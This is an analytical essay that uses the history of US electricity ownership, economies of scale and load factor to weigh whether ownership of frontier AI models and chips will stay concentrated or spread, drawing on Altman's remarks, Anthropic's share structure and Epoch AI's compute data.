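# Will frontier AI be owned centrally or widely? A test against the history of electricity

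## How electricity and AI models are made and sold

Ownership of the United States' electricity supply has changed several times since 1882. Factories, hotels and small local companies ran many of the first generators. Large private companies then took over most of the business, and towns, rural cooperatives, the federal government and households with solar panels have each come to own some of it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, is a much younger industry. A few companies train those models and sell their output, while other developers publish somewhat weaker models that anyone can download. People who expect the ownership of AI to concentrate and people who expect it to spread both cite electricity as the precedent. Judging between them requires knowing what each industry makes and sells, and which parts of it a person or a town could own.

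### From power plant to meter

Electricity reaches a customer in three stages. In generation, a power plant turns coal, gas, falling water, nuclear heat, wind or sunlight into current. Transmission lines then carry the current in bulk over long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines carry it through the streets at lower voltage to the customer's meter. The University of Texas Energy Institute's *The History and Evolution of the U.S. Electricity Industry* adds customer relations as a further function, which for most of the industry's history meant sending monthly bills and dealing with outages.

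Long-distance lines use high voltage to save energy. The power a line delivers is its voltage multiplied by its current, but the energy it loses as heat grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current, so it wastes about a hundredth as much. Thomas Edison's first systems used direct current at low voltage, so the plants had to be close to their customers. Alternating current could travel farther because transformers could raise and lower its voltage. By 1896 a plant at Niagara Falls was supplying Buffalo, more than 20 miles away. The plant, the long-distance lines and the local wires could now be in different places and have different owners. A company that owns all three is vertically integrated.

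Electricity meters count kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt is a rate of use, roughly what a small electric heater draws, and the heater uses one kilowatt-hour if it runs for an hour. American households served by private utilities paid an average of 16.50 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, up from 8.53 cents in 2000, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026). A supplier earns most of its money by the kilowatt-hour, but it has to build enough capacity, measured in kilowatts, to meet demand at the busiest moment of the year, because the wires don't store electricity.

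### Who can own the supply

An investor-owned utility belongs to private shareholders. It usually holds an exclusive franchise for its territory, and in exchange a state commission sets its prices. A municipal utility belongs to a town or city. An electric cooperative belongs to its customers, who elect its board. *Recharging America*, a law article, counts cooperatives as a kind of public power, though no government owns them. The federal government also owns power suppliers, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration, which sell to municipal utilities, cooperatives and other buyers.

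Some users own their supply. When a factory, hotel or office building ran a generator for its own use, engineers called it an isolated plant. A central station, by contrast, sells to many customers over shared wires. A house with solar panels is similar to an isolated plant, although it normally stays connected to the grid. Independent power producers own generators but no local wires, and sell their output to utilities or into wholesale markets.

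The cost of capital depends partly on who owns the business. NRG, a large independent producer, will not build or buy a plant unless it can earn 12 to 15 percent a year before tax, according to Heatmap. New York's regulators allow the utility Con Edison 8.6 percent on the same basis. Public power bodies, which borrow tax-free and have no shareholders to pay, finance projects at about 4 to 5 percent. Advocates of public power made this comparison, and some of the gap between the two private companies surely reflects risk, because NRG has to find buyers while Con Edison earns its return on wires whose customers cannot leave.

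Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the first central station, opened in 1882 with 59 customers, and by the end of the decade many American cities had small central stations. Communities could run the new business themselves, as they ran their sewers, but most left it to investors, as The Flaw's *Overcharged* (2026) recounts. Municipal utilities reached an early peak of about 8 percent of generation around 1900. By 1907 Samuel Insull, once a protégé of Edison, had acquired twenty companies and formed Commonwealth Edison. New York and Wisconsin began regulating electric companies that year, and 45 states had some form of oversight by 1914. In 1932 private utilities generated 94 percent of the industry's power, and eight holding companies (companies that control others by owning enough of their voting stock) controlled three-quarters of the investor-owned utilities. Congress created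 the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 and passed a law to break up the holding companies in 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt also set up an agency in 1935 to lend money to rural cooperatives. By 1950 the federal government generated over 12 percent of the country's power, and cooperatives and other public bodies almost 7 percent. A 1978 law required utilities to buy from independent generators. From the late 1990s about half the states opened electricity sales to competition, and in the 2010s a growing number of households began to generate some of their own power. Investor-owned utilities still distribute electricity in every state except Nebraska.

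This history is American, and so is most of the evidence on how ownership of electricity shifts, because private, municipal, cooperative and federal suppliers competed, merged and bought each other out in the United States for a century. In much of the world, a state-owned company ran every stage. Britain began with scattered local suppliers, created a public board to build a national grid in 1926, later nationalized the whole industry, and sold it off from 1990. Countries with a single owner provide less evidence about why customers or towns prefer one kind of owner to another, but they do show that a government can take over the entire business. Anyone who reads only American history will probably underrate that possibility. The AI companies in the comparison are less uniformly American, since many of the best downloadable models come from China.

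### Training a model and running it

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. Developers find the weights by training the model. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Large numbers of specialised chips repeat this process for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, so that it can hold a conversation or write a program. The processing capacity needed for all this is called compute.

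Running the finished model is called inference. The chips pass the user's request, as tokens, through the weights to produce one new token, then repeat the process for each further token until the answer is complete. A long answer therefore takes more compute than a short one, and so does a hard question when the model writes pages of reasoning before answering.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained the difference between training and inference to infrastructure investors in March 2026. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, a transcript of the interview, he compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second an adult then needs to answer a physics question. He described the output of training as "really just a file of numbers". He expects the two phases to blend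 into one continuous process eventually, but for now they are distinct enough that OpenAI has been designing a chip that only does inference.

Developers charge for inference by the token. In June 2026, The AI Pulse (2026), a newsletter, reported that one new model cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At the new model's prices, a 2,000-token request costs 2 cents and a 500-token reply costs 2.5 cents.

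A token is a much worse unit than a kilowatt-hour, though. A kilowatt-hour runs the same heater for the same time whichever plant it came from. Altman told the investors that tokens come from models of different sizes, with different amounts of reasoning behind them, and that their cost varies accordingly. The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of an answer. Altman estimated that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem fell about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model and its latest, over some 16 months, though he was unsure of the exact dates. Comparing AI prices over time, or between suppliers, requires first deciding what counts as the same product.

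### Buying output, renting machines, owning machines

Most people use a model through its developer's service, either by typing into an app or by having their software send requests to the developer's computers. In March 2026 ChatGPT cost nothing in a limited version, $20 a month for regular use and $200 for heavy use, while software developers paid by the token, according to Robo Rhythms' *Sam Altman Compared AI to Electricity. He Made the Case Against Himself* (2026). A closed model is available only through such a service. The developer keeps the weights, so it can change the price, replace the model or cut a customer off, and the customer's only alternative is another supplier.

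An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run under a licence. Someone who wants to use one without buying hardware can rent chips by the hour, often from a hyperscaler, one of the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that own very large fleets of data centers. The renter chooses the model and decides when to change it, but pays for the chips even when they are idle. Many people instead buy tokens from a company that hosts open-weight models, so they don't pay for idle chips. Several hosts can offer the same model, so a dissatisfied customer can switch hosts without changing models.

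The last option is to run the model on one's own machine, which can be anything from a laptop to a room of servers. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make this fairly easy for small models. Robo Rhythms describes local use as having "zero per-query cost", which is true only in that no supplier charges for each question. The owner still has to buy the hardware and pay for the power it uses, much as a hotel with its own dynamo in 1890 paid no electric company but had to buy an engine and coal.

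But the hotel made its own electricity, whereas a person running a downloaded model is using something that another organisation paid to train and chose to publish. Owning the machine that does the inference gives that person some independence, but not the ability to produce the next model, and electricity has no close parallel to this gap.

### "On a meter"

Altman's interview on 11 March 2026, at a Washington conference held by the investment firm BlackRock, also started the current argument over the electricity comparison. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he addressed the public's growing scepticism about AI there too. Altman said that every model provider's business would come to look like selling tokens. He foresaw intelligence becoming a utility like water or electricity, and said that "people buy it from us on a meter".

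If OpenAI has too little compute, Altman argued, either it turns customers away, or the price rises and the supply goes to the rich, or society starts to ration compute by central planning, which he thinks almost always goes badly. He proposed building enough capacity to flood the market. In July 2025, he had already said that the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2025). The phrase adapts a 1954 prediction about nuclear power, and at the BlackRock event Altman admitted that it "didn't quite work" for energy.

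Altman also said in the interview that he expects the scientific principles behind AI to become common knowledge, simple enough to "fit on a T-shirt". He compared them to the principles of the transistor, which everyone understands, although the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can still make chips that nobody else can. He thought AI companies would differ perhaps most of all in how much infrastructure they have. He was predicting that physical infrastructure will concentrate ownership even without secret knowledge, which is close to the argument that the builders of central stations made.

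The first replies came within a day. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* described people unable to pay their intelligence bills and suggested that the word "utility" hinted that the government would have to subsidize the industry. A Reddit thread drew 1,700 comments in 48 hours, according to Robo Rhythms. In one popular comment, a user argued that the analogy defeats Altman's own case because no single company owns electricity, regulators cap its price, and the public owns or controls the grid in most countries. The user concluded that an OpenAI that resembled an electric company would have thin margins and a government overseer. A clip of the remark posted on X in late May prompted more replies, and Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter* (2026) reported users' fears that a few companies would control access to advanced reasoning.

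When Altman repeated the comparison later in the year, Ridyard (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, answered that electricity comes with "a plethora of regulations and safety protocols". The legal scholar Sitaraman (2026) made the most careful version of this argument in *AI as a Public Utility*. American law has long governed electricity, railroads, telephones and grain elevators under special rules for essential services, and he argues that lawmakers could adapt those rules to AI. Others went beyond regulation and proposed public ownership, including Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

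The Reddit reply is right about regulation but less accurate about ownership. No single company owns American electricity, but in most places a single company owns the local wires, and in nearly every state that company may well belong to private shareholders. A commission that limits what the company charges doesn't change who owns it. The answer also depends on the year. In 1932, a handful of holding companies controlled most of the industry, while in 1950 public and cooperative suppliers were growing.

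Altman conceded more to his critics than they usually acknowledge. In the same interview, he said that society has to agree on the rules for AI through the democratic process, and that companies should not impose their own. But he did not offer to share the selling of AI. The dispute is over the words "from us" in his sentence rather than the metering, since municipal utilities and cooperatives also use meters.

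## What centralized and distributed ownership mean

Ownership combines at least four things, though the argument over Altman's remark treats it as one. The first is title to a machine or a model, which is the legal right to sell it, borrow against it and keep what it earns. The second is control over how it runs, what to charge and whom to cut off. The third is housing the machine, and the fourth is using what it produces. In 1890 the owner of a hotel with a dynamo in the cellar had all four, while a customer of Edison's Pearl Street station had only the use of its electricity.

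A technology can be widely used while its ownership is very narrow. People who call AI "distributed" often mean that many people use it, which is true. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data release from a research group that tracks the industry. In the 1920s, millions of American households were connecting to the grid while holding companies were buying up the utilities that served them.

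### Three split cases

A household that leases solar panels uses the electricity they generate, but the leasing company owns the panels and sets most of the terms in a long contract. A few finance companies may own the panels on thousands of roofs, so ownership can be centralized even when the panels themselves are widely distributed.

A town may own its wires and buy all its power. Its council then sets the rates, decides which streets get repairs first and can look for another supplier when the contract ends, but it has no say in how the power plant runs. Owning the wires is worth less if only one supplier's lines reach the town, because the town then has little use for its right to choose another.

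A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on chips rented from Amazon is in a similar position to the town. It controls its own copy of the weights, which the developer cannot alter or withdraw, but Amazon owns the chips and can raise the rent. The hospital can move more easily than the town, because copying a file to another cloud company takes hours and building a transmission line takes much longer. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers' clouds also sell the output of open-weight models, as they do with closed ones. If the hospital buys tokens this way instead of renting chips, it has less control, because the host decides which version runs and for how long.

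### Anthropic's shares and votes

Companies can also separate title from control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Thousands of people can now own part of a frontier developer, but they can do little with their shares except take the gains and losses, because of the company's five classes of stock, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October.

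| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
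| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The trustees have no financial interest in the company and are meant to hold it to its stated public purpose. The founders' single share outvotes everyone else on most other questions, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders cannot agree how to cast its votes, they are split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. The share lapses once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these details, and also that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5 percent of the company. On those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic.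 They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and 50.1 percent of the vote.

At the time of the filing, seven founders and four sitting trustees held the deciding votes on almost everything shareholders can settle. It is less clear which group would prevail in a dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Either way, selling shares to the public has spread legal ownership of Anthropic but left control about where it was. The utility holding companies of the 1920s also separated voting power from investment, but they did it to control other companies cheaply, whereas Anthropic says its structure serves AI safety.

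### Applications, weights, data centers and chips

AI has layers, as electricity does, and the answer to "who owns it?" changes from one to the next.

Ownership is widest at the top, among applications. A two-person company can write a program that sends requests to Claude, own the code outright and decide what it does. But the program still depends on a closed model, and therefore on Anthropic's terms.

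The developer of a closed model owns and controls its weights, although copies are usually stored in other companies' data centers. Any number of people and organizations can hold copies of open weights, but only the publisher decides whether there will be a successor.

Legal ownership of data centers is complicated. According to Epoch AI, Oracle leases its data centers and spends most of its capital budget on the computing equipment inside. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a large site that Elon Musk's company xAI built in the Memphis area, and will own part of Hyperion, which Meta is building. Some owners have pledged their data centers as collateral for loans. An investor may well own part of a data center without having any say over which models run there.

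Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) is the main attempt to count who owns AI chips. Epoch AI calculated that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. It found that Google had the most, mainly because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. This is close to the concentration of American utilities under the eight big holding companies of 1932, but the hyperscalers have no exclusive territories and compete for the same customers.

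### How good is the 71 percent?

Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses revenue and average prices to estimate how many each manufacturer has sold, then divides the total among buyers. Most of the work concerns Nvidia, which makes the majority of AI chips and has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half is split. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025 and Meta at 9.3 percent.

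Epoch AI then checks the analysts' estimates against the spending that buyers report. For 2025, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11 to about 13 percent, because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget, which seemed wrong. Epoch AI also allows for discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of all the chips at 5 to 10 percent off, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips than their share of revenue implies. It counts all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as owned by those companies.

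Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, based on their peak speed at a simple kind of arithmetic. A chip with 2.3 times the H100's peak speed counts as 2.3 H100s, even if its advantage is smaller on real work. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median result, usually with a range that covers 90 percent of the runs.

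The count leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock and records chips when Nvidia books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none of these came from the hyperscalers' purchases, so they affect its estimate for China much more than they affect the 71 percent figure. Coverage is also weaker before 2023. In another summary of the same project, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The evidence therefore supports only an approximate share of around 70 percent, rising through 2025.

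It is also nearly a year old. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because its data were not final. One sign that the rise may have slowed is that Nvidia said customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Many of those customers are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave. Others belong to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that companies rather than governments own most of their chips.

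### Most frontier developers are tenants

When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI attributes them to the company that owns them. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among their cloud suppliers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, took its new name after merging with Musk's rocket company. It is the exception among the younger developers because it built its own data centers, and it now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute doesn't go to the top laboratories.

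The 71 percent is a much better measure of who owns the chips than of who decides how they are used. A company with a long lease on chips has considerable control over them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers have reason to keep a customer of that size happy. But Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon and Google, also own non-voting shares in it and develop models of their own. Depending on them is risky even with signed contracts, as it would be for an electric company to rent its only power plant from a competitor.

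OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to own more of the chips they use, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. If they succeed, seven companies instead of five will own most of the world's AI compute. That would make the two developers more independent, but it isn't really what people mean by distributed ownership.

### Zuckerberg's manifesto

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in the company's manifesto *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, "Rather than centralizing superintelligence, we should distribute it widely." Superintelligence here means AI beyond human capacity. He proposed giving every person an AI agent that pursues that person's goals and not Meta's.

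His argument depends on a balance of power. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the same holds for cybersecurity and business. He also argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things, so the safe course is to have many that check one another. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, sell extra compute by auction, and publish some models again. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would open a version of a foundational model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks.

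Reactions ranged from mockery to qualified support. The full title of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) also calls Zuckerberg the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. The legal scholar Goodman (2026) objects in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that he would distribute models and applications but leave compute in the hands of the companies that own it. Zuckerberg wants Meta, the other laboratories and the cloud companies to build enough capacity to pursue self-improving AI and still devote most of it to individuals' goals, but Goodman points out that those companies would decide how to allocate it. She would require cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms and to disclose who gets their capacity and at what price. She also wants a public supply of compute, perhaps including "civic compute credits" that hyperscalers would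 set aside for local governments, schools and nonprofits.

Goodman mistakenly attributes more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and says Meta is trying to catch up. Epoch AI's figure of 71 percent includes Meta. The correction strengthens her case because it makes Zuckerberg one of the owners she is worried about.

The lawyer example works only if each side controls its own lawyer. If both sides hire theirs from one firm, and the firm can reassign or dismiss either lawyer during the trial, the firm holds the power even though everyone has the use of a lawyer. Publishing a model's weights answers this objection if the model is small enough to run on the user's own machine, but only partly answers it for larger models. Zuckerberg writes in the passage on security that defenders will have the advantage over criminals because more compute gets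 more intelligence out of the same model. If so, giving everyone the same model does not make them equal, and an auction for the extra compute will favor people with money, which is the outcome Altman said he wanted to avoid by building more capacity.

The manifesto also proposes that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review each release against them. But Zuckerberg concedes in the same paragraph that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", so the directors presumably depend on his votes for their seats.

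### Two arguments and six conditions

Since use is already wide, the disagreement worth testing is about title and control, and mainly about weights and chips. The argument that ownership will stay concentrated goes like this:

1. A supplier's cost for each unit of frontier AI falls as the supplier grows, because more customers share the cost of training and keep the machines busier.
2. These economies of scale will persist up to a size that leaves room for only a few suppliers.
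3. Models that others can download or copy will remain poor substitutes in the uses that people pay most for.
4. Governments may regulate the large suppliers but will leave them in private hands and in one piece.
5. Therefore a few companies will go on owning the frontier models and the machines that run them.

Altman's case for building more capacity rests mainly on the first two premises. Neither is enough without the third, because a company can be the cheapest producer of something that most customers don't need.

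The argument for distribution starts from the history of electricity:

1. Each time ownership of American electricity spread, some combination of six conditions was present.
2. Those conditions helped to cause the spread and did not merely accompany it.
3. A sufficient combination of them will arise in frontier AI.
4. Nothing peculiar to AI will cancel their effect.
5. Therefore ownership of frontier AI will spread too.

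| Condition | In electricity | What would count in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted scale economies | Bigger plants stopped being cheaper per kilowatt-hour | Bigger training runs stop paying for themselves |
| Unserved users | Private companies left most farms without lines | Developers turn away users who could cover the cost of serving them |
| Cheap public credit | Towns borrowed tax-free, and cooperatives borrowed from a federal agency | Governments finance chips at well below private rates |
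| Access to wholesale supply | Towns and cooperatives bought power from federal dams and other large plants | Small suppliers can get compute or good weights on fair terms |
| Small-scale technology | Solar panels work on a single roof | Useful models run on machines that a household or small firm can afford |
| Legal permission | States let towns supply power, and a 1978 federal law made utilities buy from independent generators | The law lets developers publish weights and lets others run and adapt them |

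No episode needed all six. Rooftop solar spread without unserved users, since nearly every house with panels was already on the grid. Rural cooperatives arose while large plants were still getting cheaper, because they could buy power wholesale and borrow from the government. Showing that economies of scale in AI are as strong as ever would therefore weaken the argument for distributed ownership but not refute it.

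Its fourth premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A cooperative that put up poles in 1938 could use them for decades, and an old plant could power a new refrigerator. A downloaded model, by contrast, starts to fall behind as soon as a better one appears. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the closed frontier. It also reported that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. Advocates of distribution can cite the short lag, but their opponents can reply that other developers would have to match this spending to keep it short.

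Both arguments could also be wrong. If a government nationalized the leading developers, as Britain did with its electricity industry, ownership of frontier AI would pass from private owners to the state alone.

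## Economies of scale: how central stations displaced private power plants

The argument for concentrated ownership of AI begins with unit costs that fall as a supplier grows. American electric companies had such costs from the 1880s until the 1960s, and in that time their central stations took over most of the work of isolated plants. Historians disagree about how much of this shift the falling costs explain.

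### When one supplier is cheapest

A firm has economies of scale if its average cost, meaning total cost divided by units produced, falls as it produces more. The usual reason is a fixed cost. Suppose a small power plant costs $1,000 a month to own and staff, and each kilowatt-hour takes 2 cents' worth of coal. Each kilowatt-hour then costs 12 cents if the plant sells 10,000 a month, but only 3 cents if it sells 100,000.

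Natural monopoly is a claim about a whole market. Write C(q) for the total cost of producing q units. One firm can supply a + b units more cheaply than two firms that produce a and b separately if

C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b).

In *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, Joskow (2007) counts an industry as a natural monopoly only if one firm can produce the output at lower cost than two or more firms could, however the output is divided among them and at every level customers might demand. Economists call costs with this property subadditive.

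Falling average cost is enough to guarantee it. Write A(q) for average cost, so that C(q) = q × A(q). If A falls all the way up to a + b, then A(a + b) is lower than both A(a) and A(b), and so

C(a + b) = a × A(a + b) + b × A(a + b) < a × A(a) + b × A(b) = C(a) + C(b).

A market can be a natural monopoly even when average cost has started to rise. In Joskow's example, the total cost of making q units is C(q) = 1 + q², so average cost falls until q reaches 1 and rises after that. If customers want 1.2 units, one firm can make them for 2.44, while two firms making 0.6 each would spend 2.72 in total, because the second firm would also have to pay the fixed cost of 1. One firm stays cheaper until output reaches the square root of 2, about 1.41. At 2 units, one firm would spend 5, while two firms would spend 4 in total.

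Whether an industry is a natural monopoly doesn't depend on how many sellers it has. *Natural monopoly and subadditivity of costs* gives the example of a firm that has a monopoly because it controls an essential input, rather than because it is the cheapest producer. So the fact that electric companies ended up with monopolies doesn't prove that those monopolies were natural.

### Fifty thousand private plants

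In 1902 the United States had an estimated 50,000 isolated plants and 3,620 central stations, according to the Bureau of the Census' *Central Electric Light and Power Stations 1907* (1910). Some of the isolated plants were much larger than many central stations. The Bureau's estimate of 65,000 isolated plants for 1907 is unreliable because the Bureau assumed that they had multiplied as fast as central stations.

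The isolated plants' share of output is more informative. McGuire and Granovetter (1999), in *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, put the share of electricity from isolated plants, including those that sold some to their neighbors, at 50 percent in 1889, 58 percent in 1902 and 58.5 percent in 1907. These figures probably include street railways, which generated power to run their own cars. The Bureau of the Census recorded 5.9 billion kilowatt-hours from central stations in 1907 and 4.8 billion from railways. If central stations produced the remaining 41.5 percent of the total, isolated plants other than railways made about 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours, or a quarter of the country's electricity. By the same calculation, they made a fifth in 1902.

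By either measure, isolated plants were still competitive with central stations 25 years after Pearl Street opened. Their share later collapsed, and by 1970 producers other than utilities, mostly manufacturers, made 7 percent of American electricity. By 1979 they made 3 percent.

Owners had good reasons to generate their own power. A building that needed steam for heating could run the steam through an engine first and get electricity almost as a by-product. McGuire and Granovetter cite a 1900 estimate that such isolated plants delivered 75 percent of the energy they produced, as heat and electricity together, compared with 8 to 11 percent for central stations that sold only electricity. An isolated plant also needed no wires in the street. Giberson's *The Central Station and the Isolated Plant* quotes the engineer H. S. Knowlton, who wrote in 1907 that central-station men were appalled by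 the "wretched load factors" of small private plants, but that the cost of distribution limited how low a central station could profitably set its price.

Factories relied especially heavily on their own generators. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that between 1899 and 1909 some 60 to 70 percent of electric motor capacity in manufacturing ran on power that manufacturers generated themselves.

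### Turbines and longer wires

Central stations had always been somewhat more fuel-efficient than private plants, because small steam engines wasted more fuel than large ones. The steam turbine made the gap far wider. A turbine uses steam to spin a bladed shaft rather than push a piston back and forth, and manufacturers could build turbines much bigger than any practical piston engine. According to a table cited in *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge* (Neufeld, 1987), the size of the largest available generator grew by 11.2 percent a year from 1904 to 1929, roughly a fourteenfold increase overall.

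Engineers measure a power plant's fuel efficiency by its heat rate, the number of British thermal units (Btu) of heat it uses to generate one kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 Btu of energy, so a perfectly efficient plant would have a heat rate of 3,412.

| Year | Average heat rate (Btu per kilowatt-hour) | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 92,500 | 3.7% |
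| 1932 | 20,700 | 16.5% |
| 1960 | 10,800 | 31.6% |
| 1970 | 10,500 | 32.5% |

The average household price fell from a little under 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at the start of the century to 5.6 cents in 1932. This fall reflects invention as well as size, so it can't measure economies of scale on its own. Even a small turbine built in 1932 was better than a small engine built in 1902. But isolated plants were hurt because so much of the improvement came in machines too large for them. A hotel that needed 200 kilowatts had no use for a 20,000-kilowatt turbine, however efficient it was.

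A central station could benefit from economies of scale only if its wires reached enough customers. An early direct-current station could serve only the few blocks around it, so it could not grow once it had signed up the customers there. Alternating current could be sent farther, which let one large station serve a whole city from beside a river or a railway, where coal and cooling water were cheap.

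Fuel savings mattered less to a manufacturer than the table suggests. Devine found that fuel for generating power, or purchased power, usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a factory's product, so halving that expense would usually have cut total costs by at most 1.5 percent. An owner whose engine still worked could reasonably ignore a saving that small for years. The floor space and attention the engine required may have mattered as much as the cost of coal.

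### Customers who peak at different hours

The other large saving came from sharing machines. A supplier that builds for the busiest moment leaves part of its capacity idle the rest of the time. Load factor, average output divided by peak output, measures how much of that capacity is used on average. A plant with a load factor of 25 percent sells a quarter of what it would sell if demand stayed at its peak all day.

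Imagine a factory that works by day and a theater that opens in the evening.

| | Factory | Theater | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 100 kW | 12 kW | 112 kW |
| 5 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 20 kW | 80 kW | 100 kW |
| 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 10 kW | 0 kW | 10 kW |
| Capacity needed | 100 kW | 80 kW | 112 kW |
| Energy per day | 1,200 kWh | 600 kWh | 1,800 kWh |
| Average output | 50 kW | 25 kW | 75 kW |
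| Load factor | 50% | 31% | 67% |

If the two customers each have their own plant, they need 180 kilowatts of generators between them. A central station can serve both with 112 kilowatts, which is 38 percent less, even if its generators are no better than theirs. It can also keep one spare engine instead of two. AI companies save in a related way by batching, which means processing many users' requests together on the same chips.

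The saving depends entirely on the difference in hours. If the theater and the factory both peaked at six in the evening, the central station would need 180 kilowatts too. Early central stations had this problem because nearly everyone wanted light at dusk. In a federal survey of 1897 and 1898, which Neufeld cites, three-quarters of the electric companies that responded got more than 90 percent of their income from lighting. Adding another thousand lamps made such a company bigger but hardly improved its load factor.

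A low load factor raised the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Central stations in 1907 had cost about $405 per kilowatt of generating capacity to build, including their wires, and they produced only about 25 percent of what their generators could have made by running constantly. (This percentage differs slightly from load factor because it also counts spare machines.) If interest and depreciation took 10 percent of the construction cost each year, they added about 1.9 cents to every kilowatt-hour. Doubling the output of the same equipment would have cut that to 0.9 cents.

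Large factories were the daytime customers that electric companies most wanted, but they stood to gain the least from joining a shared system, because pooling hundreds of their own machines had already evened out their demand. Devine reports that when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, the motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times that of the single motor that had driven the machines as a group, since the machines seldom all worked hard at once.

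### Insull's strategy

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago Edison from 1892, built his business on winning those customers. He cut prices to attract users whose demand came at different hours from the lighting peak, and he employed a sales force to look for industrial users in particular. The new customers kept his generators busier, which lowered his cost per kilowatt-hour, and the extra sales justified buying larger, more efficient generators. These cut his costs again, so he could lower prices further and attract customers who had found the earlier price too high.

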